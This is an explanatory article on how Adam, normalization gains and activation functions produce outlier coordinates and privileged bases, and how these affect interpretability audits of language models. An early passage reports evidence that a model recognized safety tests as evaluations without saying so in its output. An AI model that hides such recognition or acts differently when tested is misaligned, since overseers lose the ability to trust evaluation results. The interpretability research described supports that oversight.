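# How optimizers, normalization layers and activation functions affect whether a language model's internals can be audited

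## What an inspector looks for inside a model, and why coordinates matter

A large language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody specifies what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it produces for a given input.

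Most safety testing looks only at a model's outputs, which can leave doubt. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, METR judged the evidence against hidden goals weaker because it came from artificial test scenarios, without an in-depth study of whether the model recognized them as tests. Activations can provide evidence about such recognition. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the same model's activations into text and found cases where it represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output.

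### The residual stream, neurons and features

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Its length, d, is fixed for a given model, typically at several hundred to many thousand numbers. Every attention module and feed-forward network takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it. The vector after the last layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector (its embedding) and everything these components added. A final matrix, the output head, turns this sum into scores for the next token.

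The feed-forward network multiplies the residual vector x by a matrix W₁ to produce a wider vector. It then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to each entry separately and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to return to the original width. Ignoring constant offsets, the output is W₂σ(W₁x). The entries of the wide middle vector are the neurons.

Ideally, each neuron in a model would represent a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a neuron that has a high value whenever the token is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone changes its value by hand. Such a neuron is monosemantic. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers have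 therefore moved from neurons to features, and usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. Projecting the activation vector onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the vector pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. This works for many concepts, but Barez and colleagues treat it as only a useful approximation because of the counterexamples they list.

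Superposition is the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second recovers both exactly unless both are on at once. If each is on independently with probability p, this decoder accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder never exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are. A network can therefore pack rare features together with little loss, but an inspector who relies on simple projections may badly misread them.

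Overlap between features can make a neuron polysemantic, and so can rotation. Shi and colleagues take two features that sit on separate neurons and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The difference matters for anyone trying to make models readable through training choices, because better axes can undo a rotation but can't give every feature its own coordinate when there are more features than coordinates.

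Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for finding feature directions that do not lie on the axes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds h as Dz, a weighted sum of the columns of a dictionary matrix D. Each column is a candidate feature. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous coefficients, and λ sets the balance. Designers usually fix each column of D at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and stretching the columns, without making z any sparser. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a coefficient is high and proposes a concept for it.

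### Rotating a model without changing it

Suppose an engineer takes a finished model and rotates its residual stream, so that every vector x becomes Rx. R is a rotation matrix, which means that RᵀR is the identity and that lengths and angles stay as they were. To keep the model working, the engineer multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right, and every matrix that writes to it by R on the left. The feed-forward network then computes

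RW₂σ(W₁RᵀRx) = RW₂σ(W₁x).

The two rotations cancel before the activation function, and the result comes out rotated by R, like the stream it is added to. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of this for one block. The same holds for attention, which also reads and writes through matrices. *ARO* (2026) explains that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same R, because they all add to or read from the same sum.

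Normalization layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size before a component reads it, complicate this a little. RMSNorm, a common kind, divides the vector by its root-mean-square value. That value depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the vector doesn't change it. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain, and these gains are tied to particular coordinates. *PrismQuant* (2026) describes how to remove this dependence by multiplying the gains into the matrices that read the normalized vector, then rotating. This works on a finished model, but during training the gains stay attached to their coordinates, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts them among the exceptions to the rotation argument. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction whose entries are all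 equal.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried the rotation on a real model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer of about 200 million parameters, whose normalization used a single gain for all coordinates and did not subtract the mean, then applied random rotations to its weights. The loss (the model's average prediction error) was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by far less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. The rotated model therefore computed practically the same function, despite rounding errors, but each coordinate of its residual stream was now a mixture of all the old ones.

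None of this applies to the neurons. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because σ acts on each neuron separately, rotating or otherwise mixing the neurons before it and undoing this afterwards generally changes the function. An engineer can still reorder the neurons or, with ReLU, multiply one by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor.

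### A privileged basis need not be a meaningful one

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. The neurons form one because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. Trained models also have one in the residual stream, where certain coordinates, called outlier dimensions, carry values many times larger than the rest. That would be a strange coincidence if the axes were arbitrary. The architecture gives little reason to expect a privileged basis there, apart from the minor effects of normalization gains and mean subtraction, and researchers assumed for some time that there was none. Elhage and colleagues tentatively traced the residual stream's privileged basis to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates.

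A privileged basis gives an inspector a reason to look at single coordinates, but showing that a coordinate stands for anything takes evidence about that coordinate. Barez and colleagues pass over this distinction when they describe, in passing, the coordinate system of the feed-forward layer as meaningful because the activation function acts on each axis separately. The polysemantic neurons that their survey describes lie on those same axes. A direction can also be meaningful without lying along any axis. For example, work reviewed in the survey found that such a direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request.

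The evidence needed depends on the claim, and Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, from lowest to highest. The first requires that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than chance, and the second that it can do so to a stated accuracy. The third requires recovering the feature's actual direction. The fourth requires showing that the model still behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations, and the fifth that changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires an account in terms of features that predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. For example, a feature can be easy to decode while its direction remains ambiguous, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour through a different computation.

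### Three senses of "auditable"

A model is auditable if an inspector can find out from its internals what it computes and test whether the finding is right. People who argue that some design choice makes models more auditable usually mean the word in one of three narrower senses.

A model is readable by coordinate when the value of a single neuron, or of one entry in the residual stream, tracks a concept. This kind of readability is attractive because the inspector needs no extra tools or training, and it is the only kind that depends directly on the choice of axes.

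An inspector may be able to decompose a model with a learned dictionary, by training a sparse autoencoder and reading its coefficients instead of the model's own coordinates. Rotating the residual stream does not make this harder, because rotating the autoencoder's matrices to match gives the same coefficients and the same loss. However, the autoencoder is a second network with errors of its own, and the usual scores for such networks can be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

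An inspector may also be able to compute a component's effect on the output exactly. The final residual vector is a sum of what the components wrote, and the output head is a matrix. If the output head were applied directly to that vector, a token's score would split exactly into one contribution per component. Each contribution would be the inner product of what the component wrote with the token's row in the output head, which also stays the same under any rotation of the coordinates. This covers only the component's direct effect, not its influence through later layers. It also doesn't explain the effect, so an inspector can know that an attention module added 2.1 to the score of "Paris" without knowing why. Real models have a final normalization layer before the output head. This layer divides by a quantity that depends on the whole sum, so the inspector has to hold that quantity fixed,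 and the exact split becomes an estimate known as direct logit attribution.

A rotation applied after training therefore affects only reading by coordinate. Choices made during training could affect all three, because they change the model's final weights and so the function it computes.

### Measuring a privileged basis with kurtosis

The usual test for special coordinates is kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a set of values are. To compute it for one token's vector, an inspector divides the average of the d coordinates' fourth powers by the square of the average of their squares. (The standard definition subtracts the mean first, which makes almost no difference when the mean is near zero.) A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

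Suppose 1,000 coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and one of them is replaced by 30. The other 999 add about 3 each on average to the sum of fourth powers, or roughly 3,000 in total, while the outlier adds 810,000. The average fourth power is therefore about 813. The average square is (999 + 900)/1,000, or about 1.9, and its square is about 3.6. The kurtosis is 813/3.6, or about 225, and nearly all of it comes from the outlier.

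A random rotation of the vector spreads the outlier's 30 over all 1,000 coordinates. The typical share is 30/√1,000, or a little under 1, which is no larger than the ordinary values. The vector's length stays the same, but no coordinate stands out, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect in their trained model, whose residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation.

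They argue that if a model has no privileged basis, the kurtosis of its activations should average 3 over many tokens. Each feature should then lie along a random direction, and in a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction look like independent draws from a normal distribution, up to scale. An activation vector is a sum of such directions with various strengths. Sums of normal variables are also normal, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A value well above 3 means that the features do not lie in random directions relative to the axes, so something has privileged the axes.

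A value of 3 proves much less, because Elhage and colleagues point out that features whose own strengths follow a normal distribution would give 3 even if each had its own coordinate. They expect most features to be sparse, which would rule this case out, but the measurement cannot confirm that. A high value also doesn't show that the coordinates mean anything. An ideally readable model, in which every coordinate stands for one concept and ten of the 1,000 are on at any token, each with value 1, would have a kurtosis of about 100, which is lower than the 225 produced by one huge coordinate that carries no concept.

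Papers also use "kurtosis" for different quantities. Some report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution gives 0. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, take each coordinate's root-mean-square value over many tokens, then compute the kurtosis of those d values without subtracting their mean. Their measure is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and approaches d when one is far larger than the rest. They also use a max-to-median ratio, which is the largest absolute value in a token's vector divided by the median absolute value, usually averaged over tokens. The table gives approximate values of all four measures for invented activations with 1,000 coordinates and 1,000 tokens.

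| Activations | Per-token kurtosis, averaged | Excess kurtosis | Kurtosis of root-mean-square values | Max-to-median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values normal with variance 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Same, but one fixed coordinate is 30 at every token | 225 | 222 | 225 | 44 |
| The previous case after a random rotation | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 5 |
| All values normal, except a single value of 1,000 at one token | 4 | 1 | 250 | 7 |
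| Ten coordinates at 1 and the rest at 0, each coordinate used equally often | 100 | 97 | 1 | undefined (the median is 0) |

The measures agree when a coordinate is large at every token. They differ widely when a coordinate has an extreme value at only one token, because averaging over tokens at the end dilutes that value, while squaring before averaging preserves it. The last row matters most for an inspector. A perfectly readable set of coordinates gets the lowest possible score on the measure that He and colleagues use, because no coordinate is larger than the others on average across tokens. They built the measure to detect outlier dimensions, and it does, but an inspector can't tell from a low score whether features line up with the axes.

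Published kurtosis figures need the same care because their baselines differ. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports a mean excess kurtosis of 39.53 for a standard model and 0.02 for one without the residual stream. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports values around 3 for models trained with a modified optimizer and modified attention. The 0.02 and the 3 both describe activations about as heavy-tailed as a normal distribution. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) also calculates kurtosis without subtracting the mean, though He and colleagues found that this made no qualitative difference to their own measure. The choice of baseline matters more. A reported 3 means no visible outliers on the per-token scale, but on the root-mean-square scale it can mean that one coordinate in a thousand is about seven times the size of the rest.

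## How Adam singles out individual coordinates

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program uses a batch of text to compute the gradient, which lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights (w ← w − ηg, where w is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate). Most developers of language models have used Adam or AdamW, a close variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

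### Adam's update rule

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten steps and v roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. If m̂ and v̂ are the corrected values, the update is

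w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. A weight moves by about η at each step whether its gradient is always 10 or always 0.001. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ is small compared with √v̂, so the weight moves less.

*Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule like this as two separate choices, a set of axes and a way of scaling the gradient along them. The paper writes such updates as the gradient multiplied by UDUᵀ. Uᵀ rotates the gradient into the chosen axes, the diagonal matrix D scales each entry, and U rotates the result back. For Adam, U is the identity, so its axes are the ones in which the program stores the weights.

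These storage axes include the coordinates of the residual stream. A matrix that writes to the stream has one row per coordinate, and Adam scales each weight's update using that weight's own gradient history. Rotating the stream would turn every row into a mixture of all the old rows, so Adam would average and scale different gradients.

### One step in two coordinate systems

Suppose a model has two weights and their first gradient is (3, 1). On the first step, Adam's corrected averages equal the gradient and its square. If we ignore ε, Adam divides 3 by 3 and 1 by 1, and subtracts η(1, 1), whereas gradient descent subtracts η(3, 1).

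Rotating the whole problem by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (√2, 2√2), or about (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent subtracts η times this vector, and rotating the step back gives η(3, 1) again. Adam divides each entry by its own size and again gets (1, 1). Rotating that back gives (√2, 0), so this time Adam moves only the first weight.

The squaring causes the difference. Squaring each entry of (3, 1) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives about (5.66, 7.07), while rotating first and then squaring gives (2, 8). Reordering the weights only reorders their squares, and flipping a weight's sign leaves its square the same, so neither change creates such a difference. Adam therefore favours a particular set of axes but doesn't favour any axis within that set.

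### Which optimizers depend on the axes

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, call an optimizer rotation-equivariant if rotating the problem and the starting weights rotates every later step in the same way. They prove that SGD has this property. If R is the rotation, w the weights, g the gradient and η the learning rate, the rotated problem has gradient Rg at Rw, so SGD moves to Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg), which is the original next point rotated. The same holds for SGD with momentum, which uses a running average of past gradients.

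Singh (2026) gives a more general test in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. An update that depends only on the current gradient matrix G is equivariant exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix computed from GGᵀ. Rotating the gradient to GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity, so the new update is the old one times Q. A rule that applies the same nonlinear function to every entry always fails this test.

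Gradient descent passes, as do two optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon replaces the momentum matrix with its nearest orthogonal matrix, and Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices built from earlier gradients. Adam fails, as do three related optimizers: RMSProp (roughly Adam without the first average), Lion (which keeps only the sign of each entry) and Adafactor (which estimates v from row and column averages). Singh also tested scalar-Adam, which passes. It replaces all the entries of v with their average, so every weight gets the same step size.

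Singh tested whether this matters in practice by using nine optimizers to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix from measurements that many different matrices would fit. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, every run of an equivariant optimizer came closer to the true matrix than any run of a non-equivariant one. Moving gradually from Adam to scalar-Adam cut the error from 0.576 to 0.201, although scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data. A version of Adam that was equivariant but still gave different rows different step sizes closed only about 30% of the gap, so axis dependence was only part of the problem.

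He then looked for the same effect in attention. An attention head compares tokens using two matrices, one for queries and one for keys, and its scores depend only on the product of the two. Rotating both matrices in the same way therefore leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition, starting each pair from weights that differed only by such rotations. With Adam, the two models' outputs differed from the first step, by about 10,000 times more than when he perturbed the starting weights by 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the difference between their query-key products was 56% as large as the product itself. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the pairs stayed as close as rounding errors allowed. These were two-layer models, but he confirmed the same pattern at the width of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

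Suppose the architecture has no preferred axes in the residual stream and the starting weights come from a normal distribution, which makes every rotation of them equally likely. With an equivariant optimizer, rotating the starting weights rotates the trained weights in the same way, so the trained model is equally likely to have any orientation. Large values would then line up with single coordinates only by coincidence, and the per-token kurtosis should be close to 3.

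Adam removes this guarantee, but that doesn't mean outlier dimensions will appear. In the example above, Adam's first step was spread more evenly over the axes than the gradient was. A vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. The symmetry argument explains how Adam can make the axes matter, but not why a few coordinates end up far larger than the rest.

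### Rotating the residual stream during training

Elhage and colleagues traced outlier coordinates to Adam by ruling out other causes. Their 200-million-parameter model had 1,280 residual coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of these exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a large test batch. The outliers remained when the researchers replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes.

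Rounding was another suspected cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that models might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against such a benefit in the forward pass (the computation from input to output), but rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

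To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations built into them. In the first, every component applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and reversed it when writing back. The components therefore all computed in one basis, while the stream used another. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two components shared a basis. The rotations sat next to ordinary matrix multiplications, so they didn't limit what either model could compute.

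Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the model with a shared rotation, however, heavy tails reappeared when the vectors were rotated into the basis the components used, and they were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. In the model with independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers.

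The outliers thus followed the basis in which the program stored the weights, which is also the basis in which Adam scales its updates. A single layer apparently contributes little, and large outliers emerge when many layers work along the same axes. The model without a common basis trained just as well, so the shared axes seem to be an unnecessary side effect of training. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally, because they had not trained a model without it and could not rule out another mechanism.

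Other rotations do slow Adam down. Maes and colleagues left the network unchanged but rotated the gradients before Adam processed them, then rotated the resulting updates back. Mixing all the parameters slowed training by 16% in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and by 96% in a small vision transformer. Mixing only the weights that feed the same neuron did not slow training. Training even sped up when they used a rotation computed from the gradients and refreshed every 200 steps. Adam evidently gets some of its speed from the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues' rotations mixed only residual coordinates and left the neurons separate, so their result suggests that the residual axes contribute little of this speed.

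Preferred axes may help other optimizers too, though the evidence is weaker. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) added offsets to attention that break its rotational symmetry. This improved the results of SGD with momentum and of SOAP, two optimizers that at least roughly respect the symmetry. The comparison used only two random seeds per optimizer.

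### Replacing Adam with SGD

Training the same model with SGD is the more direct test. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

*From Attention to Activation* reports a similar comparison for a 130-million-parameter model trained on web text. All four versions used a normalization layer with a single gain and a modified attention function that lets a head give little attention to every token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

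| Optimizer | Relative training length | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 8 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | 8 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |

Comparing the four optimizers separates the effects of Adam's two averages. SGD with momentum, which only averages the gradient, produced almost no outliers. RMSProp, which only divides the gradient by the root of the average squared gradient, produced many, and Adam, which does both, produced the most. Plain SGD trained a clearly worse model, so its low kurtosis could partly reflect poor learning. Poor learning doesn't explain the result for SGD with momentum, which reached a lower perplexity than Adam, though only with eight times as much training.

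To avoid the difference in training length, He and colleagues used a task on which SGD is as fast as Adam. They trained a six-layer feed-forward network to classify small images. Adam gave higher kurtosis than SGD with or without normalization layers, and with them, SGD's kurtosis fell during training. Adam's kurtosis peaked at about 40, far below what it reaches in language models. In a vision transformer trained with AdamW, kurtosis rose to about 20 and then fell sharply. Kurtosis therefore depends on the task as well as the optimizer.

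Outliers also depend on other parts of the architecture. *From Attention to Activation* includes runs with OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rule to randomly rotated gradients. OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis to 3.0 in the setting of the table, but kurtosis was 323 with standard attention and 381 with a separate gain for each coordinate. In longer runs with standard attention, kurtosis on the first token was 446 with OrthoAdam and 515 with Adam, while on later tokens it was 20 and 142, respectively. Changing Adam's axes therefore removed most of the outliers that appear throughout a text, but left most of the massive activations, which are extreme values that appear only at particular tokens, typically the first.

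These comparisons are strong evidence that Adam's scaling causes outlier dimensions in small models. But the language models trained with SGD had at most 130 million parameters, and SGD is so slow that the same test would take a lot of compute at larger sizes.

### Changing Adam's settings

Tuning Adam's hyperparameters can also partly reduce the outliers it produces, which is practical in larger models. He et al. varied the learning rate and ε, measuring outliers by the kurtosis of root-mean-square values. In models of about 130 million parameters, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing training. At 1.2 billion parameters, lowering it to 0.0006 had the same effect.

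Changing ε is a more specific test. When ε is much larger than √v̂, the denominator of Adam's update is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. As ε increases, this happens first for weights with small gradients. In the 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis averaged over three seeds fell steadily as He and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Training was not noticeably slower for values below 3 × 10⁻⁴. Below 10⁻⁶, changing ε made little difference to kurtosis.

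The size of the effect varied between setups. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on books and Wikipedia, raising the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.001 increased kurtosis from 46.7 to 61.4, and then raising ε from its default of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered it only to 43.6. At 7 billion parameters, the same change in ε reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10. It also slowed training significantly, although an ε of 10⁻⁵ had done no harm in the 130-million-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter run used only 6 billion tokens and very little tuning, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown better settings could have avoided.

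The ε results extend the evidence to a much larger model and answer a possible objection to the SGD comparisons, that SGD differs from Adam in more than its scaling. The learning-rate results are less informative, because a lower learning rate changes every part of training. Adam doesn't produce large outliers in every architecture. He and colleagues kept peak kurtosis below 10 at 7 billion parameters with ordinary AdamW by removing the standard normalization layers and making a few related changes.

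### Why a few coordinates grow so large

A possible explanation is that Adam amplifies weak but steady gradients. If one weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step and another's is randomly 1 or −1, then over 1,000 steps SGD moves the first weight by η in total and the second typically by about 32η, because most of the random steps cancel. Adam divides the first gradient by 0.001 and the second by 1, so the first weight moves by about 1,000η and the second still moves by about 32η.

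Rotating these two weights by 45 degrees puts the noise in both coordinates. Adam then divides both by about 0.7, and the steady direction moves by only about 1.4η in total. In this example, Adam amplifies a steady gradient a thousandfold if it lies along an axis but hardly at all if it lies halfway between two axes. A larger ε would weaken the amplification, as in He and colleagues' experiments.

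Real models show something similar, at least for massive activations. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied the weights w that write to each residual coordinate. Their measure of how strongly the gradient g makes these weights grow is

G = −⟨w, g⟩/‖w‖²,

where the numerator is large when the update points in the same direction as the weights themselves. Weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate set by a coefficient λ, so the weights can grow only if G exceeds λ. In Pythia-410m, a public model with 410 million parameters, λ was 0.01 but G was only around 0.0001 for the large coordinates. The raw gradients were therefore about a hundred times too weak to maintain them. When McClendon and colleagues replaced g with the gradient after Adam's scaling, G rose above λ for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for randomly chosen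 ones.

They also trained a 51-million-parameter model with different amounts of weight decay. The peak size of its massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the weight decay, so quadrupling λ cut the peak by about half. This is consistent with a balance in which Adam grows the activation and weight decay shrinks it. The balance doesn't explain which coordinates stay large. In Pythia-410m, some large coordinates later collapsed even though their values of G overlapped with those of the coordinates that stayed large.

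Which coordinates Adam singles out appears to depend largely on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds had no coordinates in common among their top three. This is to be expected, because Adam works the same way however the coordinates are ordered, so none starts with an advantage. In the run that McClendon and colleagues followed closely, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Because the coordinates vary between runs, an inspector who works out what an outlier dimension does in one model cannot expect the same coordinate to do it in another.

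He and colleagues looked for an explanation in the arithmetic of kurtosis. If a training step changes an activation x by Δ, its fourth power becomes

(x + Δ)⁴ = x⁴ + 4x³Δ + 6x²Δ² + 4xΔ³ + Δ⁴.

The first-order term, 4x³Δ, can be positive or negative. The second-order term, 6x²Δ², can't be negative, and for a given Δ it is larger where x is already large. It also grows with the square of the learning rate. In a model trained without momentum, second-order terms drove most of the growth in the fourth powers. A lower learning rate, a larger ε or SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, made these terms smaller. With momentum, as in normal Adam training, the first-order term dominated instead, so the account is weakest for the setting that developers use most.

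A convolution kernel is a k × k grid of weights that a network applies to each patch of an image. The inputs to a kernel rarely average to zero, so the gradients of all its weights share a common part. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that when the gradients consist only of this common part, Adam moves the kernel's mean k times as far as it would move a single parameter. In three vision transformers that read images in 16 × 16 patches, they measured ratios between 12.5 and 15.7, close to the predicted 16.

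The weights that write to one residual coordinate could share a gradient in the same way, which would let Adam shift the whole coordinate quickly, but Ding and colleagues did not test this. A shared gradient also would not explain why outliers line up with the axes, because randomly rotating the weights reduces their amplification only from k to about 0.8k, whereas OrthoAdam's random rotations removed most of the outliers on later tokens.

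By the end of training, many outliers in language models have a large component shared across tokens. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) splits each of the largest 0.1% of activations into the coordinate's average over tokens and the token's deviation from that average. The deviations made up most of the outliers early in training, but the average later accounted for a substantial share of many of them. A gradient that keeps pushing a coordinate in one direction could produce this pattern, although the analysis doesn't trace the growth of the average to Adam.

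Other theory confirms that Adam's behavior depends on the choice of axes, but it doesn't predict outliers. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) concerns a family of classification problems whose best decision boundary is curved. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while adaptive methods such as Adam learn a curved one close to the optimum. After even a small rotation of the data, the adaptive methods also learn a straight boundary, and for almost all angles it is worse than gradient descent's. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports that the main directions of curvature in the loss of trained networks lie closer to the axes than random directions would, which is when per-coordinate scaling works best. Maes and colleagues checked three existing assumptions about why Adam benefits from its usual axes and found that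 none fully explained the effects of their rotations.

It is also possible that models need something large in the residual stream whatever the optimizer. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers work together with normalization to rescale the other features. Normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, so a large component in any direction would have this effect, and Adam might only determine that it lies on an axis. Neither kurtosis nor the largest activations in the table above can show whether this is true, because both could miss a large component spread over many coordinates. For example, a value of 432 spread evenly over 768 coordinates, a typical width for a model of that size, would add only about 16 to each, which is similar to the maxima of 13 and 18 in the models trained with SGD.

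## How normalization layers contribute to outlier dimensions

Removing the standard normalization layers let He and colleagues avoid most outliers while still training with Adam. This is surprising because the main operation in these layers, dividing a vector by its size, treats all directions alike.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Both common normalization layers are versions of one formula. For a token's residual vector x with d coordinates,

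Norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − cμ)/σ + β,

where μ is the average of the coordinates, σ is the root mean square of x − cμ, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors with d entries each. LayerNorm sets c = 1, so it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm sets c = 0 and β = 0, which leaves γ ⊙ x/RMS(x).

In this formula, mean subtraction and the gain both depend on the axes, but only the gain treats coordinates differently. Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is equally far from every axis, so removing it favours no coordinate. With two coordinates and γ = (2, 1), the gain doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same operation turns (1, 0) into (1.5, 0.5) or (1.5, −0.5), depending on the direction of rotation, which no per-coordinate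 gain can do. If something in normalization favours particular coordinates, the gain is the most likely cause.

The gain's effect also depends on where the normalization layer is placed. Most current language models are pre-norm, so each component computes x + F(Norm(x)), where x is the residual stream vector and F is attention or the feed-forward network. The gain then scales only the copy of x that F takes as input. Older post-norm models compute Norm(x + F(x)), so the gain scales the residual stream itself.

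### The gain hypothesis

The idea that gains cause outlier dimensions comes from research on BERT, an early post-norm language model. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) searched BERT's layers for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average. In the base version, two of the 768 coordinates met this test in at least half the layers. The same two had abnormally large values in the vectors of up to 95% of tokens.

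Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Suppression* that one of these coordinates, number 308, had both an extreme gain and an extreme value after LayerNorm. The biases were too small to matter much, at roughly 0 to 3 when outputs reached −60. When the researchers moved the gain into the operations that follow LayerNorm, which leaves the model's function unchanged, the outliers in LayerNorm's output became milder. But the same coordinates already stood out before the gain was applied, so something else must have caused the outliers that the gain amplified.

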